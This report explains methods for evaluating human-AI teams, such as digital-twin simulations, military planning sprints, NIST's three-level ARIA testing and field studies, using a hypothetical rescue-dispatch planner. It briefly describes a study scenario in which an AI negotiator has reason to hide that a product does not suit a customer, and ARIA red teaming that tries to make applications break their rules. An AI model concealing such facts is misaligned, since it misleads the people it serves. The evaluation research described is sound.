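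Time is probably the hardest part of real work to reproduce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found that researchers had focused on how teams divide and coordinate work, and much less on how teams form and how they improve over the long term. A controlled study could bring the same crews back every week for two months to give habits such as trimmed notes time to develop. It would cost more per crew, and some crews would drop out, perhaps the ones who liked the model least.

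## Can simulated people stand in for human team members?

Suppose the rescue service wants to compare four variants of its planning model, testing each with six team compositions (two experienced dispatchers, two beginners, one of each, and so on) in five scenarios, with ten repeats. That makes 4 × 6 × 5 × 10 = 1,200 sessions. With two dispatchers working three hours per session, the study would take 7,200 person-hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. The supplier would probably replace at least one of the variants before the study ended.

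Simulated dispatchers could work through the same list without leaving the control room short of staff. They could also fill the 598 sessions that testers need for a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 200 sessions. But the chance is 95% only if the event is as common with simulated dispatchers as with real ones. If it is a fifth as common, the chance falls to 45%. Repeating a simulation ten times may also add little, since the simulated patients in the British study of medical chatbots usually chose the right action in all ten runs or in none.

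### DARPA's argument for digital twins

DARPA, the US military's research agency, created the Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams programme to develop this approach. In its programme description, *EMHAT*, the agency points out that researchers have studied human teams for over a century but have made comparatively little progress in evaluating teams that include machines.

The agency argues that generative AI makes this gap more serious. People differ and developers can fine-tune AI agents in many ways, so evaluation has to cover the range of team behaviours "that might emerge". Ten kinds of dispatcher and ten versions of the planner make 100 pairings, and a bad habit may develop in only one of them. DARPA therefore wants researchers to generate varied, realistic digital twins, have them work with AI systems on tasks that resemble military operations, and study what such teams can and can't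 do.

One of the two measures it names is the team's task completion rate relative to a baseline. The description doesn't specify the baseline, so the measure could be human gain, synergy or something else.

The other measure is how the AI adapts to explicit or implicit feedback from the simulated people. A simulated dispatcher might type "keep the plans short" or just delete the last paragraph of every draft, and the testers would check whether later drafts got shorter. But adaptation isn't always good. If the deleted paragraphs mention the hiker's bad knee, a model that adapts well will stop mentioning it. Testers also need the completion rate to tell helpful adaptation from harmful adaptation.

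### Building and running a twin

*Compound AI for Decision Advantage* (Volkova, Cassani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Aptima, a contractor on the programme, builds its twins. The software first draws scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from a normal distribution. It uses correlations from earlier personality research, so more agreeable twins tend to be less neurotic. GPT-4o then turns the scores, together with an age, profession and level of education, into a written profile.

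Each twin also has a role and a memory. In Aptima's rescue missions the roles are medic, engineer and transporter, and only the engineer can clear debris, so the others must sometimes ask for help and wait. The memory holds facts, skills and past experiences. At each step the software searches it for entries related to the current situation and adds them to the model's prompt. If a twin dispatcher's memory includes a plan with an invented trail, the twin might check the next plan more carefully.

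A twin needs somewhere to act. Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, present VirT-Lab, which builds a simulation from a description in ordinary English. The user describes the mission and adjusts each member's personality, role and backstory, and the system draws a two-dimensional map with rooms, walls and victims. GPT-4o-mini then plays the members. A run works like this:

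1. The software tells each member where they are, what is around them and how their last action turned out.
2. The model replies with an action, a request to talk to someone, or a decision to do nothing.
3. A language model checks whether the action is possible on the current map. If it isn't, the software asks again.
4. A scheduler puts the events in order of time, so that one member can walk down a corridor while two others talk. In a group conversation, the software predicts who would speak next and ends the exchange when it becomes repetitive.
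5. A log records the state of the map and each member's actions and stated reasons.

After the run, the user can interview the simulated members with rating scales or open questions. But the answers are newly generated text and may not explain the members' earlier actions. One of the 12 people who tried VirT-Lab noticed that the answers didn't always match what the members had done. Testers should rely on the log and use the interviews only for ideas about what to look for in it.

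Simulation can also be slow. Runs with five members on the most complex maps took 12 hours on average. Doing 1,200 such runs one after another would take about 600 days, so the rescue service would have to run many at once and pay for the computing.

### Simulated rescuers compared with real ones

Almutairi and colleagues compared VirT-Lab with data from an earlier experiment in which teams of three people rescued victims in the video game Minecraft. The researchers recreated one mission in VirT-Lab, with 35 victims and the same three roles, and ran it 20 times. Afterwards, the simulated team members filled in a modified version of the survey that the real participants had answered.

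The real participants gave their teams higher ratings on all six topics: communication, coordination, trust, emerging leadership, confidence in the team, and team processes. The gap was largest for coordination and leadership and smallest for trust. These are self-ratings, so they don't show whether anyone actually led or coordinated less. The trust result is also weaker evidence because the researchers had set the members' trust in one another to high in ten runs and low in the other ten. AI agents had advised the real teams, but the simulated teams seem to have had no such adviser, so the study tested simulated human teams rather than human-AI teams.

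Another of their experiments raises a more serious doubt. They switched off parts of the system one at a time, with three runs each on an easy map. The complete system rescued all 35 victims in an average of 731 steps. Without memory, the team needed 1,062 steps. Without any communication, it needed 718, slightly fewer than the complete system. If communication makes no difference to a mission, researchers can't use that mission to study what happens when communication goes wrong. Almutairi and colleagues call the search task relatively simple. A mission in which one member holds facts that another needs would be a better test.

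Trust is harder to simulate than a search. In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had five small models from that year play a rescue team in 300 conversations of 100 turns each. They simulated only the talk, with no movement or rescues, so nothing could go wrong with the mission. They then compared the language with the log of one real mission.

All five models were too positive, even compared with a real team that had been more successful than average, and they rarely produced language that challenged authority. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the real team when its prompt included an example conversation and the mission's outcome. But that example came from the same mission the researchers used for comparison, so the model may have copied its tone.

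Nguyen and colleagues used emotional and social language as a proxy for the twins' trust, because an exploratory analysis of real teams had linked such language to trust ratings. The proxy is weak for twins, since a model that is polite by default will sound trusting whatever the AI does. The researchers also expect some standard trust experiments to fail with twins. A person may feel betrayed when an AI acts without integrity, or may respond to a robot's body, but a twin lacks the emotions and senses to react in these ways. They expect changing the AI's competence or transparency to work better, but their validation study was still to come.

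They also found it difficult to simulate abrasive people, partly because commercial models have safeguards against hostile output. Simulation would otherwise be an obvious alternative to putting a deliberately toxic colleague into a real team, which is hard to justify ethically.

### The same experiment with twins and with people

The most direct way to check twins is to run the same experiment once with twins and once with people. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with five scenarios in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*. In two, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a product didn't suit the customer. The two sides had partly conflicting goals, so they were not strictly teams, and the results may not carry over fully to a control room.

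In the simulations, GPT-4o played both sides. Cohen and colleagues gave the simulated people high or low extraversion and agreeableness. They also varied the AI's warmth, expertise, adaptability, skill at inferring what the other side thinks, and transparency. A transparent AI showed its partner some of its reasoning. They report 2,000 simulations, although the design they describe, with ten runs per combination, gives 5 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 1,000. They then recruited 290 people online, who each had one conversation with the AI.

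In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidates' personality mattered most. Extraverted candidates had warmer conversations, agreeable ones won fewer points, and the AI's attributes had little effect. With real candidates, the AI's attributes mattered most, especially its transparency, and personality had weaker effects. A language model rated the AI's communication higher when the AI was transparent, but people who saw its reasoning found the AI less believable and less expert.

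The sales scenario is more worrying for anyone choosing a design by simulation. Transparency had the strongest effects both in the simulations and with people, but in opposite directions. A language model rated the transparent AI less truthful in the simulations and more truthful with people, although the people thought it less truthful. In the scenario about a health organisation, the simulations and people agreed fairly well.

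Personality might have too much influence on a twin because a model prompted to play a highly agreeable candidate is agreeable in every message, while a real candidate may also be tired, in a hurry or in need of the money. Similarly, a person who reads that the AI plans to start with a low offer may resent it, but a twin receives that reasoning only as more text. Cohen and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

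The human study may also have missed some real effects of personality. Of the 290 participants, 265 counted as high in agreeableness, and in one scenario only two counted as low. With groups of 265 and 25, the standard error of a difference is about 1.8 times as large as with two groups of 145. This imbalance can't explain the whole contrast between people and simulations, because extraversion also had weaker effects with people, and the sample was much better balanced for it (118 high, 172 low). The statistical method also provides no significance tests, and each of the 25 combinations of scenario and AI design had only about 12 people, so the general pattern is more believable than any single effect.

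Cohen and colleagues cite a larger comparison from 2023, in which Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology experiments with language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in people. These results suggest that simulated people are more useful for finding possible effects than for estimating their size.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

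In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves customers of an airline or a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, they had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, and also tried 31 models in that role.

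Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour. For each habit, such as how often a customer's message is polite, they take the simulator's rate M and the human rate H and calculate

100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

A simulator scores 100 on a habit if it shows the habit as often as people do. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48, on politeness. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates at each level, and subtract the average gap from 100. The sixth compares the ratings that simulated and real customers give the agent. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index.

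| Part of the index | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information each message contains | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for clarification and expressing doubt | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions when things go wrong | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

People score below 100 because the researchers compared three groups of participants with one another, and people differ. The index weights all six parts equally, which won't suit every tester. Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7. A tester measuring how often a search succeeds can mostly ignore communication style, while one looking for trimmed notes should care most about how much information people pass on. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

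The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the simulators behave. A real customer might say that she needs help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulated one may give her full name, email address, order number and purchase date in the same message. When the agent makes a mistake, the simulated customer politely suggests another approach instead of complaining. The agent therefore doesn't have to ask for missing details or calm anyone down.

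This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing one habit at a time. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, put nearly twice as many names and numbers into each message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty following complex instructions. The benchmark's automatic check of success is also questionable, because the people playing the customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful.

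A more realistic prompt doesn't necessarily help. The researchers wrote one for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was only one attempt, so other prompts might still work, but it shows that correcting one habit can make others worse. Testers therefore need to recheck the whole simulator after each change.

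### Predicting people and acting like them

SimBench tests a simpler skill: whether a model can predict how a group of people will answer a multiple-choice question. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 data sets, which include moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys, and tested 45 models. They scored each prediction by comparing it with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

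score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from uniform guess to people)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. Suppose that 70% of people would send a second search crew and 30% would not. A model that predicts 80% and 20% is ten points away and the uniform guess is 20 points away, so the model scores 50. A model that predicts 90% and 10% is no closer than the uniform guess and scores 0. (The full version divides by the average distance for the whole data set, to avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly.)

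The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better, since scores rose with model size. Scores also correlated strongly with results on a difficult knowledge test (r = 0.94). Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can correctly describe most customers as vague and impatient and still write like a helpful assistant when it plays one.

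Hu and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Nearly all commercial chatbots have had such training. Many of the failures that testers look for in teams start with an unusual person, so a simulator that tends towards the typical answer will produce too few of these failures.

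Simulated people may also be too competent. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, had models play a hunting game. A player can catch a hare alone for one point or try for a stag, which earns five points if the partner tries too and nothing otherwise. They measured agreement with expert judges by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two larger models scored about 0.6, while the 30 human participants scored 0.07. Justus and Baber treat this as evidence that the models are consistent, which is fair, but the members of a real rescue team are not experts in game theory. The models behaved like the "golden" crews that the Department of Defense warns testers not to use. Adding a line such as "You are risk averse" to the prompt did make their choices more varied.

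### Three uses that need different evidence

Whether simulated people are good enough depends on what the testers want to learn. The simulation can be much less realistic if testers are using it to identify possible problems than if they are using it to predict how often those problems will occur.

Simulated people can help testers find behaviours to look for in real teams. The rescue service could run 1,200 simulated sessions, search the logs for odd patterns, and look for those patterns in a few sessions with real dispatchers. A false lead does little harm beyond taking up some of the testers' time, so the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, but it must be able to produce the behaviours in question. Testers can check this by seeing whether the twins develop, without prompting, a few habits already seen in real teams, such as handing over more of the writing after praising the AI's work.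 They should also give the twins a task that depends on communication.

Simulation is most useful for this purpose, but a run that finds no problems is only weak evidence that a human team would have none. For example, twins that start each run without memories of earlier shifts have neither the time nor the reason to start trimming their notes, so the simulation won't show whether people would. Simulations whose users rarely complain will also miss problems that arise when people lose patience.

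A buyer who only wants to know which of four planners is best doesn't need accurate scores. If simulated dispatchers added 14 points to every planner's score, the order would stay the same. But they may raise some scores more than others, which can change the order. Suppose planner A succeeds in 60% of searches with real dispatchers and planner B in 55%, because B copes badly with incomplete notes. Simulated dispatchers who write complete notes might raise A to 65% and B to 70%, and the buyer would wrongly choose B.

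To validate a simulated ranking, testers have to run several systems with both simulated and real people and compare the two rankings. Four systems can finish in 24 orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would match the real order about 4% of the time. With three systems the chance is one in six, so a match would be weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the systems broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

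The evidence on whether simulators rank agents in the right order is mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which simulators with user profiles agreed better with human evaluations, which supports giving twins traits and roles. But Zhou and colleagues' own human study used only one agent, so it couldn't test ranking. In the older image-guessing game, the further-trained AI did better with a bot partner but not with human partners. For now, it seems reasonable to use simulations for screening, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, but only to eliminate a planner that does far worse than the others.

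To estimate how often a team will succeed in real searches, testers need simulated people who match real ones both on average and in how much they vary, for the same task, system and kind of user. The evidence for simulated people is weakest for this use. If they don't match real people, running more sessions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. For example, if an agent succeeds in 77.8% of 1,200 independent simulated sessions, the 95% confidence interval is about 75% to 80%, but the true rate with people could still be 63.6%.

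Testers can use a small human study to correct a large simulation. They run all the tasks in simulation, run a sample of them with people as well, and add the average difference to the simulated average. This removes the bias but adds noise. If real and simulated scores vary equally between tasks and have a correlation of r, the variance of the corrected estimate is about 2(1 − r) times what it would be with the human results alone. The correction therefore saves human sessions only if r is above 0.5. For conversations with GPT-4o, ChatBench's simulator had a correlation of 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.63 after, which would give factors of 1.18 and 0.74. The fine-tuned version would have replaced about a quarter of the human sessions, while the original version would have made the estimate worse. A service that can't measure r should assume it still needs the full number of people.

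### When the twin and the AI share a model

Cohen and colleagues used GPT-4o for both the simulated people and the AI they talked to. This is convenient, but it could give both sides the same blind spots. Suppose an AI planner neglects creek beds because they rarely appear in its training data. A simulated dispatcher that runs on the same model will probably approve the plan, while a human dispatcher who has worked in the county for twenty years will ask about the creek.

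How this affects the results depends on the scoring. If the scenario has a hidden true position for the hiker, the search fails, and the simulated team looks worse than a real one would. If the same model also judges the plans, it may pass them, and nobody notices the problem. Sharing a model could also make a team look too good. When the planner writes "the north approach", a twin on the same model will probably read the phrase as the planner meant it, but a real dispatcher may think of a different road.

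Neither of the two main comparisons with people tests this directly, but Zhou and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence. Their agent was an OpenAI model, so if a shared developer mattered a lot, OpenAI's models should have distorted its success rate most. Among the general-purpose simulators in their main table, GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap from the human results, at 17 percentage points, but GPT-4o had the smallest, at just under 10. The simulators' ranking on the index also stayed largely the same when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the agent. A shared developer therefore doesn't seem to be the main influence on the results. However, models from one company can differ a good deal, and the index doesn't measure whether a simulated user overlooks the agent's mistakes.

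Testers could measure that with two models, A and B. Each writes 100 plans containing mistakes, and a twin based on each model reviews all 200. Suppose twin A catches 30% of A's mistakes and 50% of B's, and twin B catches 35% of B's and 45% of A's. On average, the twins then catch 32.5% of the mistakes made by their own model and 47.5% of those made by the other. The 15-point difference is the drop in detection caused by sharing a model, because averaging cancels out differences in the twins' skill and in how obvious each model's mistakes are. Real dispatchers should review the same plans, in case twins based on either model miss the same mistakes.

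## What do exercises, field tests and checks after release add?

Real and simulated people can also take part in the same test. Military trainers have long combined them in live, virtual and constructive simulation. In live simulation, real people operate real equipment on a pretend mission. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as pilots do in a flight simulator. In constructive simulation, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment.

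The rescue service could combine all three in one evening. One real crew would walk a hillside with radios, a few volunteers would drive simulated vehicles, and a computer would move ten more crews around the map. The computer-controlled crews would keep the dispatchers busy at little cost. The real crew would add late answers and misheard trail names, which simulations tend to lack.

The scheme dates from 1991 and doesn't account for AI teammates. *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding them, building on earlier work by Loper and Sitterle. People and equipment could still be real or simulated, but the AI would have to be either real or absent, because a simplified copy can't represent how the real one performs. Running the real AI is usually practical because it is software. Under this proposal, a test of a real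 AI planner with human digital twins is a constructive simulation with real AI.

Holland and colleagues propose new categories only for AI that adapts or learns, and leave other AI in the old scheme. A language model that its supplier has frozen might wrongly be left in the old scheme, although its plans still vary from run to run. Testers should use the real model whichever scheme applies.

Holland and colleagues give an example in which human analysts and a swarm of drones hunt for a terrorist leader. A drone spots what may be clothing at a cave entrance and asks an analyst to check. Then a helicopter crashes, and the drones and analysts split into two groups to handle both problems. This is a good test of coordination, since a request can easily get lost when the drone that made it moves to the other group. But the example is only an illustration, and they report no results. They also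 warn that such exercises are expensive and that participants may struggle to tell live entities from simulated ones. A dispatcher who does know which crews are simulated may take risks with them that she wouldn't take with real people.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers spend about two weeks with battle managers, who direct forces in combat, and build tools to help them plan. The table draws on three official accounts: Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*; Department of War (2025), *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*; and Henley (2026), *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

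| Exercise | Who took part | What the AI produced | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Five software teams; US and Canadian battle managers | Possible actions towards a target, from attack to rescue | Decisions seven times as fast; three times as many valid solutions; errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Seven software teams; US battle managers | Matches between weapons and targets | Answers in under ten seconds; 30 times as many options; accuracy on par with people's |
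| DASH 3, September 2025 | Seven software teams; US, Canadian and British operators | Full courses of action, including routes, fuel and support | Up to 90% faster; 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

DASH 1 had the clearest design. The battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Because the unaided run came first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed, but it could explain part of the gain in valid solutions. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

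In DASH 2, two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. At that rate, a battle manager would have about three minutes to consider 300 options for each problem, or about 0.6 seconds per option. No battle manager can read that fast, so the quality of the few options at the top of the list matters far more than the total number.

Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the programme, was also more cautious about quality than the official account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that the AI wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to write three, but that not all the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Catching such errors takes expertise, and any measure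 of speed should include the time spent looking for them.

The 97% from DASH 3 needs even more care, because it belongs to the best tool, while the 48% appears to describe the human plans as a whole. Selecting the tool with the highest score tends to overstate how good that tool is. If all seven teams had tools whose plans were viable 90% of the time, and judges rated 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 97% by chance alone. The real numbers may have been quite different, but nobody outside the programme can tell without the other tools' scores.

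Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave more reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. The operators also had to use unclassified imitations of their usual networks. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the 97% had reformatted all the data for its tool in advance. So the comparison was partly between people who had just read a briefing and software that its developers had carefully prepared.

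The published speeds don't quite agree either. Henley reports that people took about 19 minutes and the AI under one, a reduction of about 95%, but the same account gives "up to 90%". The AI probably was faster, since the difference is far too large for these problems to explain, but its advantage in quality is much less certain.

The accounts also don't give the number of operators or plans, who judged whether a plan was viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Above all, the DASH 3 figures compare people's plans with the machines' plans but include no score for plans that operators edited or chose with the AI's help, so human gain and synergy are both unknown. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2, and those results would be more useful to other testers than another speed figure.

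In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger exercise called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the operators acted as expert evaluators, while developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response. One captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could now do five or six in that time. This is a good way to build software, but the crews were practising while the tools were changing, so the improvement can't be credited specifically to the practice or to the software changes. In July Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing.

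Another DASH that month compared baseline runs with runs using suppliers' tools, and software displayed measurements of each run in real time. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures.

### One task at three levels

The US standards agency, NIST, has tried a more systematic way to connect laboratory tests with ordinary use in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing that use the same task. In model testing, testers send the application a fixed set of prompts to confirm that it does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would, although in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions".

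Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' report for the agency. The three tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal around someone's dietary needs, and planning a trip. Each task stood in for a more serious risk. Plot spoilers, for instance, represented private or dangerous information.

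NIST (2025) published the test materials, which show how much the three levels of testing differed. For the television task, model testing consisted of three prompts about *Friends*. Red teamers had to get the application to reveal an ending or withhold something harmless. Field testers could ask about any series for as long as they wanted, and then filled in a questionnaire. An application broke its rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so it couldn't pass by refusing to answer.

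NIST then combined trained annotators' judgements with the testers' ratings into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published one example for each task.

| | Trip planning | Television | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column describes a different application and task, so results can be compared only within a column. The trip planner did well on fixed prompts and worse once people were involved. The meal planner did worst on fixed prompts, perhaps because these included awkward requests that ordinary users rarely make, such as one for a barbecue that was "the more raw, the better". A buyer who saw only the model tests would have been too confident about the trip planner and possibly too worried about the meal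 planner.

In all three examples the overall score equals the highest of the three levels. This rule is cautious, but the separate scores are more useful because they show where the problem lies. NIST is still working on how to measure uncertainty, so the differences have no margins of error. The pilot showed that one evaluation can combine all three kinds of test. Its examples suggest that the kinds can give different results, but the pilot doesn't show how often this happens. ARIA is not a certification programme, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes.

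Judging the conversations was difficult too. Annotators reviewed 508 of them. When they reached the question of whether the application had broken a rule, they couldn't decide 111 times (15%), answered yes 185 times and answered no 445 times. Several of these judgements may concern the same conversation, so the counts don't give a failure rate.

ARIA pairs one person with one application, so it leaves out interactions between colleagues. The rescue service could still follow one task through the three levels. It would first give the model fixed notes about a hiker with a bad knee, then have a dispatcher try to make the model invent a trail, and finally run an ordinary shift with the same kind of call. If the injury is reported at the first level but left out at the third, the cause is probably how people use the model.

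### Tracing one failure before testing for it

Exercises and field tests are too expensive to use for everything. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to look for likely failures on paper, while the design is still easy to change. The method has five steps, shown here using the example of the dispatchers who trimmed their notes and stopped reading them.

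1. **Draw who does what, with an arrow wherever information passes.** The caller talks to the first dispatcher, whose notes go to the model. The model's plan goes to the second dispatcher, who sends out a crew. Another arrow carries the notes straight to the second dispatcher.
2. **Mark the points where people and the machine interact.** There are two: the notes going in and the plan coming out.
3. **Ask general questions about each point.** Some concern the machine, such as whether a small change in its input changes its output a lot, and how it reports uncertainty. Others concern the person, such as whether she uses the output as the designer intended.
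4. **Restate the answers for this job.** The plan may omit an injury without warning that the notes didn't mention one. The second dispatcher may treat the plan as a replacement for the notes.
5. **Trace causes and effects through the drawing.** The first dispatcher shortened her notes because the model seemed to work better with short ones. The crew then searches a ridge that a man with a bad knee couldn't have climbed.

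The second step marks only contact between people and machines, so it misses the arrow between the two dispatchers, where much of this failure occurs. Testers cover that arrow in the last step, when they trace the whole drawing, but marking every arrow from the start would be safer.

Larwood and colleagues point out that a design can amplify or dampen a failure as it spreads. Here the two habits amplify each other, because reading the notes matters most when the plan is incomplete. Adding the line "injuries: not asked" to the top of each plan might dampen the failure.

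The testers can also use the analysis to decide what to test, and in what order. They could start without dispatchers, by giving the model 50 pairs of notes that are identical except for an injury, and checking whether the plan changes and whether the model flags missing details. Next, they could show dispatchers plans that omit a fact and log whether they open the notes. Only then would they pay for a study over several weeks to see whether the habit develops and whether the new line on the plan prevents it.

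There is no evidence yet that the method finds failures that experienced testers would miss. The paper demonstrates it on a fictional air traffic control system, inspired by a real incident in 2023 in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it declared a fuel emergency. The paper concentrates on the middle three steps and offers no fixed method for tracing. The steps were also easy to apply to the trimmed notes because that failure was already known. Before release, someone would have had to imagine that dispatchers would change how they write.

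### Two studies of programmers at work

Workplace studies can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but they have their own limitations, as two studies of software developers show. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The developers brought 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI tools, which dated from early 2025.

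The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by about 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

The slowdown is specific to the tools and developers studied, and is little evidence about AI in late 2026. The more lasting lesson is that the developers' estimates differed from the measured result. The captain's estimate of five or six tasks an hour in MASH is the same kind of evidence as the developers' estimates. He may be right, but only a timed comparison could confirm it.

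METR began a larger study later in 2025. In February 2026 it explained that it had to change the design because developers increasingly didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. Developers who returned from the first study were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower, and METR considered the data unreliable.

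Refusals of this kind make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks where AI helps, only 20 of the remaining 70 benefit, and the measured saving falls to 14%. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

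The rescue service should therefore measure its dispatchers' performance before it introduces the model. A year later, they may refuse to work without it or have lost some of their skill, and either would spoil a baseline measured then.

The second study, by He and colleagues in July 2026, covered 802 developers. Their output rose, and human review became the constraint. The same can happen to dispatchers. If writing a plan takes ten minutes and checking it takes five, one dispatcher can finish four plans an hour. If a model cuts the writing to one minute, that step is ten times as fast, but she finishes only 2.5 times as many plans, or ten an hour. If the model's subtle mistakes stretch the check to eight minutes, she finishes fewer than seven.

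Testers should time the work from the first call to the crew's departure, because timing only the drafting would show the tenfold gain but leave out the wait for checking. They should also record how many plans are waiting to be checked and how the checks change as the queue grows, since the easiest way to clear it is to stop reading carefully.

### What to watch after release

Ordinary use provides far more sessions than any study, but each failure affects a real search. At 2,000 incidents a year, the rescue service would take less than four months to reach the 598 sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-200 failure at least once.

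Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in which recommendations operators accept. Suppose the dispatchers received 150 plans a month from the model and sent out 60% of them unchanged in the first month and 95% in the sixth. Chance can't explain a change of that size. The plans may have improved, or the dispatchers may have stopped checking them. To find out which, a supervisor could take 20 accepted plans a month, compare each with the recorded call, and count the facts missing from the plan.

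Updates need testing as well as monitoring, because the service can test the new version before anyone depends on it. A full team study after every update would be too expensive, so it makes sense to base each retest on what changed.

| What changed | Least that should happen |
|---|---|
| The model, its prompt, its settings or the documents it searches | Repeat the model tests |
| Something dispatchers would notice, such as the screen or the length, order or timing of the plans | Add a small team study |
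| Who decides, who sees which information, who the users are, what incidents the model handles, or whether it can act without approval | Run a full team study |
| Nothing anyone knows of, for six months | Run a small team study |

If a smaller test finds a clear decline or a new kind of mistake, the service should run the next larger one. For the model tests, it could replay the 200 old searches with both versions. If about 70% of the plans succeed and each version writes one draft per search, the difference between the versions has a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points, so a five-point fall could be chance. Several drafts per search would usually make the comparison more precise. The service should store the old version's drafts in advance, in case the supplier withdraws that version.

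A small team study might use 20 incidents and concentrate on behaviour: which facts reach the crew, how long mistakes last, and whether anyone still opens the notes. A full study would have all three arms and run long enough for habits to form.

The National Academies advise testing with users before updates, and the Department of Defense advises monitoring in service. Retesting after any change of model, prompt or settings follows from Dobslaw and colleagues' strict view. The rule's three sizes of test, the triggers for each, the sample sizes and the six-month interval are inferences from these sources and the studies described above. A service with more incidents or higher stakes should probably test more often.

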